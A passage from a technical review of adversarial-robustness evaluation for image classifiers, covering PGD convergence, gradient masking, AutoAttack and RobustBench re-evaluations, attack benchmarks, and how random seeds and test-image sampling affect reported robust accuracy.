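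Wang acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images and estimates that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on the leaderboard. Sampling error may also contribute to that difference, because Wang used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. With 2,500 images and an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

Wang argues that comparisons between networks remain fair because every network faced the same attack, but this is true only if the shorter attack misses about as many images on each network. Logit pairing is a counterexample because it mainly made the attack slower. Results for Wang's own defence also need caution, because its output can jump when the input changes slightly, which makes gradients unreliable. To deal with this, Wang attacked smoother stand-ins for the network and added an attack that uses no gradients. Those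 are sensible precautions, but a test at 100 steps on a few hundred images would have shown more directly whether the attack used enough steps. The smallest improvement in the paper, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is smaller than the estimated error.

### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve shows only that one attack, with a particular loss function, step size and set of starting points, has converged on one network. Adversarial examples that the attack missed may still exist within the budget. In the two-value example, the attack would never find an error in a small area around (8, 5), because it only alternates between (8, 4) and (8, 6).

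Doldo and colleagues found evidence that real attacks miss errors in this way. In one experiment, they restarted the attack from a new random point whenever it entered a loop, for up to 500 steps in total. This lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points on the four CIFAR networks where loops began early. The attack from the original image had already finished on nearly all of those images, so running it longer would have found almost none of the additional errors.

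Other attacks can find many more adversarial examples than PGD. On the CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD was up to 7 points higher than the leaderboard's AutoAttack figure. The difference was at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and under 1 point on all but one of the ImageNet networks.

The kind of network that Ilyas and colleagues tested with 2,500 steps has also had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated their own training images by much the same method and trained ordinary networks on them. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, so even 1,000 steps can miss errors that other attacks find. This does not refute the 48.27%, because the budgets are so different. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation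 with an l2 length of 0.87, more than three times the limit in the 2019 test.

The A3 network's accuracy fell by only 1.65 points between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, but AutoAttack lowered it from 57.01% to 47.28%. The same network without A3 fell from 47.51% to 44.28% under AutoAttack. A3's advantage shrank from 9.5 points to 3.0, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

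Gonçalves and colleagues looked for gradient masking and found none of the usual symptoms. More steps lowered accuracy, larger budgets lowered it further, and the gradient-free attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones. They also cited the steady gap between the two PGD curves as evidence that the improvement was real, but the gap would also be steady if PGD missed a similar number of extra errors on the A3 network at every step count.

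A 30-step attack with a different loss function provided a clue that didn't depend on AutoAttack. On the network without A3, this attack was slightly weaker than 100-step PGD, giving an accuracy of 48.19%, but on the network with A3 it lowered accuracy to 52.33%, almost 5 points below the PGD result, with less than a third of the steps.

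## The AutoAttack re-evaluation of published defences

PGD can stall because its loss function is unsuitable or its step size is wrong, and running it for more steps corrects neither problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed these two settings for many overstated results. They built AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported.

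### When the gradient vanishes

PGD attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The network gets its probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total. If there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the picture shows a cat, the gradient of this loss is

∇ₓL = p_dog · (∇ₓz_dog − ∇ₓz_cat)

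where z_dog and z_cat are the logits. The bracket is the direction that raises the dog score relative to the cat score, which is what the attacker needs. The factor in front of it shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident that it sees a cat.

Multiplying both logits by the same positive number never changes the label, because the higher logit stays higher. It does change the probability:

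| Logits for cat and dog | Probability of dog | Value in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| 300 and 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |

Single precision cannot store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last row the whole gradient becomes zero. PGD then stops moving the input, whether it runs for 50 steps or 5,000. Half precision causes the same failure at lower confidence.

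Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD with 100 steps was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective. In a larger test with 5 restarts, robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss was 78.94% at all three step sizes they tried, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Switching to the CW loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, lowered robust accuracy to about 40%.

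The CW loss avoids the exponentials, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 3 for cat (the correct class), 1 for dog and −1 for bird, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, and adding the same number to each logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network is correct and positive only when it is wrong.

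The denominator also favours points where the two highest logits are close together and the third is well below them, so the label is about to change. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each network and found that CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. CW did better on some networks, including that of Atzmon and colleagues, so no single loss is best for every network.

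### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD in which the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. Its initial step size is twice the budget (16/255 on CIFAR-10), so it can cross the whole permitted range in one step. At set checkpoints, it either halves the step size or keeps it. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and can make finer adjustments later.

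At each checkpoint, the attack halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. These rules would break the loop in the one-pixel example, where PGD alternated between 2 and 4. At most half of those steps raise the loss, so the step size would drop from 2 to 1, and the next step would reach the error at 3.

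Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The point zₖ₊₁ is where ordinary PGD would go next. In the one-pixel example, with a budget of 8, the first step goes from 0 to 8. Ordinary PGD with the same step size would then go back to −8. Auto-PGD makes three-quarters of that move (−12) and adds a quarter of its previous move (+2), so it lands at −2. The next step reaches 3, where the attack succeeds. It lands exactly on the peak by luck, but the example shows how momentum reduces the back-and-forth swings that a very large step causes.

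Croce and Hein compared fixed-step PGD with momentum to Auto-PGD on two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. Its loss soon levelled off below what Auto-PGD reached, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better final result. When Auto-PGD was allowed more steps, it explored for longer, so its loss rose more slowly but finished higher. They concluded that "judging the strength of an attack by the number of iterations is misleading".

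### The same computation with different settings

Croce and Hein also ran fixed-step PGD on their collection of networks with 100 steps and 5 restarts. That is 500 gradients per image, the same as PGD-50-10. These are the results on five CIFAR-10 networks with the cross-entropy loss and no momentum:

| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
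| One-step training, random start | 46.10% | 45.93% | 47.45% | 45.60% |
| PGD training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

The first network is from Shafahi and colleagues, the second from Wong and colleagues and the third from Mądry and colleagues. On the first, which was free-trained, changing only the step size changed robust accuracy by more than 4 points. The usual step size of ε/4 was not the best for that network, but it was within 0.2 points of the best fixed step size on the other two.

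Plain PGD with the largest step, 2ε, beat Auto-PGD by several points on the networks trained with feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, two later training methods. A step of 2ε sends every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the perturbation budget and never settles. Croce and Hein describe it as an informed random search and think it does well where a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for gradient-based attacks. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size, but its halving rule probably makes it settle too early on such a surface. On most other networks, the large step did significantly worse.

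The choice of loss had an even larger effect on the adversarial-interpolation network. Every figure below comes from the same number of steps and restarts:

| Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |
| CW | 67.00% | 66.61% | 57.87% |
| DLR | 59.16% | 56.77% | 46.72% |

Measured accuracy varies by 25 percentage points for the same amount of computation. The paper that introduced the method reported 68.7%, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 36.45%.

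Such large differences were unusual. Across 43 networks, the best all-round fixed-step attack was PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with CW. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 49.46%. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW lowered the average about five times as much as adjusting the step size automatically.

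### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with the cross-entropy loss and nine times with a targeted form of the DLR loss, using 100 steps each time. Each targeted run aims at a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10 the nine runs cover every wrong class, and on larger datasets they cover the nine that score highest on the original image.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, rather than maximising the loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. AutoAttack makes nine targeted runs of FAB, also with 100 steps each. It then runs Square Attack, the random search that had exposed the weakness of logit squeezing on MNIST, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

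AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes the leaderboard's procedure, which runs the attacks one after another, each only on the images that have survived so far. For an image that survives all four, the two Auto-PGD attacks alone can take 1,000 gradients, twice as many as PGD-50-10, so part of AutoAttack's extra strength comes from extra computation.

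The targeted runs matter most for fast-trained networks such as the one Wong and colleagues released. They had reported 46.06% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 45.90%, and five untargeted runs with the DLR loss were slightly weaker, giving 46.64%. Nine targeted DLR runs lowered it to 43.22%, just above AutoAttack's final 43.21%. An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class seems easiest to reach at the start, while a targeted one also tries classes that turn out to be easier. The targeted DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though it also used nine runs instead of five.

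### How far the published figures fell

The main comparison covered 49 networks with no random components. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 of them and more than 30 points below for eight. The median drop was 3.9 points. Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others from released code. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences may partly reflect the choice of images.

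Only one network's robust accuracy did not fall under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81% for it, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%. Their evaluation had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradients per image. A very thorough PGD attack can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes far more computation.

The largest falls in robust accuracy changed the ranking of the defences. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Seven networks had higher published robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which reduced that network's figure from 47.04% to 44.04%.

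No single component was reliable on every network. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack on its own and under all four together:

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
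| Pang and colleagues | 31.40% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.50% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.40% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Pang and colleagues trained their network with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss. An evaluator who attacked it only with cross-entropy would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust, although it had no robustness. FAB failed completely on k-Winners-Take-All, whose loss surface is jagged, while Square Attack did best there. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component, as it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack.

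Croce and Hein also tested networks whose output varies randomly from one run to the next. They adapted the attacks for these networks, for example by averaging 20 gradients at each point. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

These tests show that AutoAttack is stronger than most earlier evaluations, but not how close its results are to true robust accuracy. That can be checked directly on two networks trained to be provably robust. On an MNIST network, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The original paper's attack had given 96.38%. On a CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points on the MNIST network and 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 network. The error could be larger on other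 networks, because networks designed for proofs may be easier to attack accurately.

### PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack on fast-trained networks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used AutoAttack to check GradAlign for gradient masking, including at a budget of 16/255. FGSM-RS is one-step training from a random start.

| Training | Budget | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 8/255 | 47.58% | 44.54% | 3.04 points |
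| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 45.10% | 42.80% | 2.30 points |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 16/255 | 28.88% | 20.56% | 8.32 points |

At 8/255, GradAlign's lead shrank only from 2.5 points to 1.7. This is reasonable evidence against serious masking, because a network that depended on masking would probably have lost much more accuracy than the one it was compared with. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on only 1,000 test images, so the size of the remaining lead is somewhat uncertain.

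They describe the result at 16/255 as the same tendency, but AutoAttack cut the PGD-50-10 figure by 29% there, compared with 6% at 8/255. They gave no AutoAttack results for other methods at 16/255, so it is unclear whether GradAlign causes the larger drop or PGD-50-10 is a weaker test at large budgets. PGD-50-10 also put two-step training with GradAlign 0.9 points ahead of the one-step version at that budget, but this is weak evidence that two-step training is more robust, because the attack missed errors on at least 8% of the images.

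On RobustBench, a GradAlign network has 43.93% robust accuracy, Wong and colleagues' one-step network has 43.21%, and Shafahi and colleagues' free-trained network has 41.47%. The last two had almost equal published accuracies under PGD, at 46.06% and 46.19%. The GradAlign network's robust accuracy is only 0.7 points higher than the one-step network's, and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The leaderboard's top entry has 73.71% robust accuracy, but it used a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images.

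### Defences that AutoAttack overestimates

RobustBench uses AutoAttack because it needs no tuning and had improved on almost all published evaluations. To enter, a network must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard test works well on all of them.

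Even among accepted entries, AutoAttack can miss many errors. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any known evaluation has found, and ranks networks by it. In three entries, researchers added a component to an existing robust network:

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
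| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The replaced values are constant, so gradients through them are zero and give an ordinary attack no information. The adapted attack used Auto-PGD and computed gradients through a differentiable approximation of MeanSparse, a technique Athalye and colleagues had introduced for such cases. The neural ODE component passes the network's internal values through a differential equation. The adapted attack on it included adversarial examples made on the original network, which also fooled the modified one.

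In all three cases, the network with the added component appeared more robust than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust under the adapted attack. The first MeanSparse entry's 75.28% under AutoAttack would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of the network it was built on, but its 73.10% under the adapted attack puts it second.

Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning for unreliable results to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a symptom of gradient masking. They added this rule because of k-Winners-Take-All, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. The leaderboard marks that entry and the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse entries. The warning detects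 only failures that a short random search reveals, so a score can be overstated even without a warning.

### Testing the attacks themselves

An evaluation also depends on the code that runs the attack. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a common test that runs each attack on the same set of robust and ordinary networks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

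The benchmark gives every attack the same total number of forward and backward passes through the network. It keeps the best adversarial example each attack finds rather than the last one, which avoids the silent successes that Pintor and colleagues had found in common attack libraries. For each attack, it plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It then combines these curves into one that shows the lowest robust accuracy any attack reached at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve comes to the combined one, with 100% for an attack that matches it everywhere. The final score is an average over the networks, so an attack cannot rank highly by doing well on only one or two.

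Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, but its score depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART, another widely used library. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two papers could therefore report Auto-PGD results with the same number of steps but have used attacks of very different strength.

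An attack could have a high score and still miss many adversarial examples. The combined curve contains only errors that at least one of the 102 attacks found, so the benchmark cannot reveal a weakness they all share. The score also covers a range of budgets, so an attack could do well overall but less well at the one budget an evaluator cares about.

### The case for plain PGD

Doldo and colleagues, who developed the method for stopping PGD when it enters a loop, argue that plain PGD is still a strong enough baseline to be worth running first. On ImageNet, their 1,000-step attack with a fixed step size came within 1 point of the RobustBench figure on four of five networks and used far less computation than AutoAttack. The results agreed less closely on the CIFAR datasets.

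Doldo and colleagues also report that PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but this evidence is weaker. On four of seven CIFAR networks, they measured robust accuracy between 7 and 12 points higher under Auto-PGD than under PGD. One of these was Carmon2019, with 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had tested the same network and got a similar figure under PGD, 61.86%, but their Auto-PGD figure was almost 8 points lower, at 61.47%. This suggests that something went wrong in the later Auto-PGD runs, although Doldo and colleagues used the code released with AutoAttack. On the other three networks, the two attacks were within about 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two.

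They also object that the original comparison's PGD, with five fixed runs of 100 steps, wastes computation because many runs enter a loop before they finish. But restarting at each loop had gained at most 0.34 points, so fixing this weakness would have changed few of the 2020 results.

PGD can overestimate robustness on ImageNet, despite the good agreement on recent networks. Croce and Hein tested an older ResNet-50 on 1,000 images at the same budget of 4/255. PGD with a step of ε/4 gave a robust accuracy of 31.4%, and AutoAttack gave 27.6%. An evaluator cannot know the size of this gap in advance, but can save computation by running PGD first and then using slower attacks only on the images that the network still classifies correctly, as Doldo and colleagues recommend.

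## One training recipe repeated with five random seeds

Adversarial training involves many random choices, including the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and, in some methods, the starting points of the training attack. A seed fixes these choices, so training again with the same settings but another seed gives a different network with a different robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used five seeds for each recipe in their main comparison because final robustness could vary widely at large budgets. Two years later, in *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) repeated several of the same recipes with three seeds each.

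These are both groups' PGD-50-10 results on CIFAR-10. The number after each ± is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run was from the average.

| Training | 8/255, five seeds | 8/255, three seeds | 16/255, five seeds | 16/255, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 ± 0.56 | 46.08 ± 0.18 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90 ± 0.98 | 46.03 ± 0.36 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
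| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24 | 48.14 ± 0.15 | 28.88 ± 0.70 | 26.64 ± 0.27 |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43 ± 0.40 | 49.58 ± 0.08 | 9.92 ± 14.00 | 9.60 ± 13.37 |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04 ± 0.79 | 51.33 ± 0.31 | 33.24 ± 0.52 | 32.22 ± 0.64 |

At 8/255, every standard deviation is below 1 point. At 16/255, the standard deviation for two-step training is larger than its average in both groups' results.

### Averages that match none of the runs

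On SVHN at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five runs of free training averaged 43.16% with a standard deviation of 12.3. They did not list the separate runs, but the published figures are enough to work out what probably happened. At 12/255, all five runs of the same method ended as constant classifiers, which give every image the same label. An attack cannot change a constant classifier's prediction, so clean and robust accuracy were both 18.5%, the share of images with that label.

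Suppose one of the five runs at 8/255 also ended this way. The other four must then have averaged 49.3% to bring the overall average to 43.16%. Four runs at 49.3% and one at 18.5% have a standard deviation of 12.3, the same as the published value. For clean accuracy, four runs at 89.6% and one at 18.5% have a standard deviation of 28.4, which also matches.

So the average is 6 points too low for the runs that worked and 25 points too high for the one that failed. The failed run also affects the ranking. Two-step training averaged 47.28% on the same task, ahead of free training's 43.16%, but the four successful free runs were about 2 points above the two-step average. Someone choosing a method would want to know that free training usually did better and that it failed in one of its five runs.

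The five two-step runs at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 can't be separated as clearly. Their results add up to 49.6 points, and a standard deviation of 14 requires at least one run to have scored about 30% or more, which leaves at most 20 points for the other four together. One or two runs therefore kept most of their robustness, and the rest lost nearly all of it to the same catastrophic overfitting that affects one-step training.

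FGSM with a random start has a standard deviation of zero at 16/255 because every run collapsed, so a small standard deviation does not mean that training worked.

### Three-seed results for N-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their method, N-FGSM. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget to each training image, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping the resulting perturbation.

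N-FGSM scored 48.12 ± 0.07 at 8/255 and 27.67 ± 0.93 at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with it at eight budgets on CIFAR-10, eight on CIFAR-100 and six on SVHN, with three seeds each. None of these 66 runs appears to have collapsed. In one of the 22 settings, SVHN at 12/255, they increased the noise to three times the budget because the default did not work well, so the count leaves out any failures with the default noise.

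Their results for other methods show the collapse setting in gradually as the budget grows. If k of n runs survive with the same accuracy and the others score zero, the standard deviation divided by the average is

√((n − k) / k)

With three runs, this ratio is 0.71 if two survive and 1.41, the maximum for any three accuracies, if only one does.

| Training | Budget | Average | Ratio | Likely results of the three runs |
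|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 38.13 ± 0.15 | 0.00 | all near 38% |
| 2-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | 14/255 | 22.89 ± 15.26 | 0.67 | two near 34%, one near 1% |
| 2-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 9.60 ± 13.37 | 1.39 | one near 29%, two near 0% |
| 2-step PGD, CIFAR-100 | 14/255 | 10.55 ± 7.51 | 0.71 | two near 16%, one near 0% |
| 2-step PGD, CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 4.79 ± 6.75 | 1.41 | one near 14%, two near 0% |
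| Free, CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 22.99 ± 16.26 | 0.71 | two near 34%, one near 0% |

The average robustness of two-step training on CIFAR-10 fell from 38% to 23% to 10%, mostly because fewer runs survived. Among the runs that did survive, robustness fell more slowly, from about 38% to 34% to 29%.

Some disagreements between the two groups are too large to blame on seeds alone. On SVHN at 8/255, free training averaged 0.01% in de Jorge and colleagues' three runs, while none of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five seems to have fallen to zero. If all eight runs had been equally likely to collapse, the chance of the three collapses all being de Jorge and colleagues' runs would have been 1 in 56. A difference in the recipe is a more likely explanation. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the budget gradually over the first five epochs on SVHN.

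On ImageNet at 6/255, the two groups saw different methods collapse. FGSM with a random start collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, while plain FGSM collapsed in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.08% compared with 16.49% for the random start. Neither group reported repeated runs, and their training schedules differed, so these results are weak evidence about which method is safer on ImageNet.

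### Training seed, attack seed and test images

A published robust accuracy can vary for three reasons, and the standard deviations above mostly measure only one of them, the training seed.

The seed's effect depends heavily on how the network was trained. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks without adversarial examples, changing only the seed. They then tried to prove for 100 test images that no adversarial example existed within a small budget. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Robustness may have varied so much more than in the adversarially trained networks above because ordinary training doesn't control it directly. Some of the variation could also come from differences in how easy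 the networks were to verify, because the program stopped after five minutes per image.

Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that did well on some images did well on others. They split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was above 0.96, so some networks were consistently easier to certify than others. On photographs of the surface of Mars, it was as low as 0.31. Choosing the best of several seeds on one small set of images may therefore improve results little on another.

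The attack has its own seed, which sets PGD's random starting points. This seed affects the result only on images where some starts succeed and others fail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are like this, and a full attack with ten restarts has an even chance of fooling the network on each. The number of successes would then vary by about 1.6 images, or 0.16 percentage points. Extra restarts had little effect on most of Wong and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which suggests that such images are usually rare.

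To measure this variation, an evaluator has to repeat the attack without retraining the network. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) does this with three seeds for an attack that uses no gradients. In one analysis, Pan instead kept the attack seed fixed so that the attack used the same starting points on every saved version of the network.

Evaluators can pool successes from different attack seeds, as they do with random restarts, but taking the best result from several training seeds makes a method look better than it usually is.

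The third source of variation is the choice of test images. If a network's robust accuracy is p and the evaluator draws n images at random, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. If Andriushchenko and Flammarion had drawn a new sample of 1,000 images for every run, sampling alone would have produced standard deviations of about 1.6 points at 8/255. Theirs were all below 1, so they almost certainly tested every run on the same images. That makes the methods easier to compare, but the ± figures then leave out most of the uncertainty about how the networks would do on other images. Reducing this uncertainty takes more test images, such as the full 10,000, rather than more seeds.

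The choice of images might explain some of the differences between the two groups' results. At 8/255, all five recipes scored higher in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion may have drawn slightly harder images, but small differences in training could have had the same effect. At 16/255, GradAlign and 10-step training scored lower in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, so harder images can't be the whole explanation.

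### Comparing two networks on the same images

Comparisons on the same images are more precise because images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. Suppose network A withstands the attack on 500 of 1,000 images and network B on 475. On 75 images only A succeeds, and on 50 only B does. The gap is 2.5 points and its standard error is roughly

√(75 + 50) / 1,000

or 1.1 points. If the evaluator had tested the networks on separate samples, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and a gap of 2.5 could easily have been chance.

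How much this helps depends on how often the networks fail on the same images. Pan compared 16 healthy networks on 500 images under AutoAttack and found that mostly the same images were hard for each network. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. A collapsed network had a correlation of only 0.39.

### Intervals from three or five runs

If the results of different seeds are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a method's average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side with three runs and 1.2 with five. These multipliers assume that the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by one less than the number of runs. The SVHN figures for free training match only if Andriushchenko and Flammarion divided by the full number of runs, five, and de Jorge and colleagues' ratios match only if they divided by all three of theirs. For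 standard deviations calculated with the full number of runs, the multipliers are about 3.0 for three runs and 1.4 for five.

FGSM with a random start scored 45.10 ± 0.56 over five seeds, with an interval from 44.3% to 45.9%. At 8/255, 10-step training scored 1.6 points higher than two-step training, with an interval of about 0.5 to 2.7 points. Ten-step training is therefore probably better on these images, but it is unclear by how much.

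With three seeds, even a 1-point gap can be hard to interpret. N-FGSM beat GradAlign by 1.03 points on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, but the interval around that gap extends roughly 2.5 points either side. N-FGSM was also ahead at 10/255, 12/255 and 14/255, which strengthens the case for it.

The standard deviation is uncertain with so few runs. In a separate experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five 10-step networks at 8/255 and got 50.48 ± 0.20, compared with 50.04 ± 0.79 in their main comparison. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate from five runs, or six times the estimate from three. De Jorge and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.07 for N-FGSM is therefore weak evidence that the method is unusually stable.

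An interval around the average is of little use when some runs collapse, because the results then form two separate groups. For the five two-step runs at 16/255, even the smaller multiplier gives an interval from about −7% to 27%. Accuracy can't be negative, and at least one run was above the upper end.

### The chance of missing a collapse

If a recipe collapses in one run out of five, an evaluator who trains with three seeds has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no collapse. With five seeds, the chance is 33%.

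| True collapse rate | Three seeds all survive | Five seeds all survive | Ten seeds all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the collapse rate when no run has collapsed. At 95% confidence, the limit is 63% after three runs and 45% after five. Ruling out a rate of one in five takes 14 runs without a collapse. For N-FGSM, the limit on the average rate over all those settings is about 4%, based on 66 runs, but each combination of budget and dataset has only three runs.

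Pan makes this calculation for a method tested with four seeds, none of which collapsed, and notes that the true rate could still be as high as 53%. The method keeps a running average of the network's weights and returns to it when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Without this safeguard, two of four runs collapsed:

| Seed | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
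| 0 | 79.84% | 54.94% | about 50.7% |
| 3 | 79.28% | 54.98% | about 50.7% |
| 1 | 92.58% | 25.62% | 7.57% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 24.61% | 7.48% |

The AutoAttack average is 29.1%, but every run differs from that average by more than 20 points. The PGD-50 results indicated a problem with seeds 1 and 2 but still overstated their robust accuracy by about 18 points.

With the safeguard, all four runs finished between 50.19% and 50.61% under AutoAttack, but the safeguard acted only in seed 2. Seed 1 had collapsed without the safeguard, but this time it finished at 50.40% even though the safeguard never acted. The same seed number evidently had not produced the same run. Pan warns that adding measurements to the training code can change which seeds collapse, because they alter the sequence of random numbers. The safeguard therefore prevented a collapse in only one of the four runs, although Pan also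 prevented that seed's collapse by resetting the weights at a fixed epoch.

### What to report

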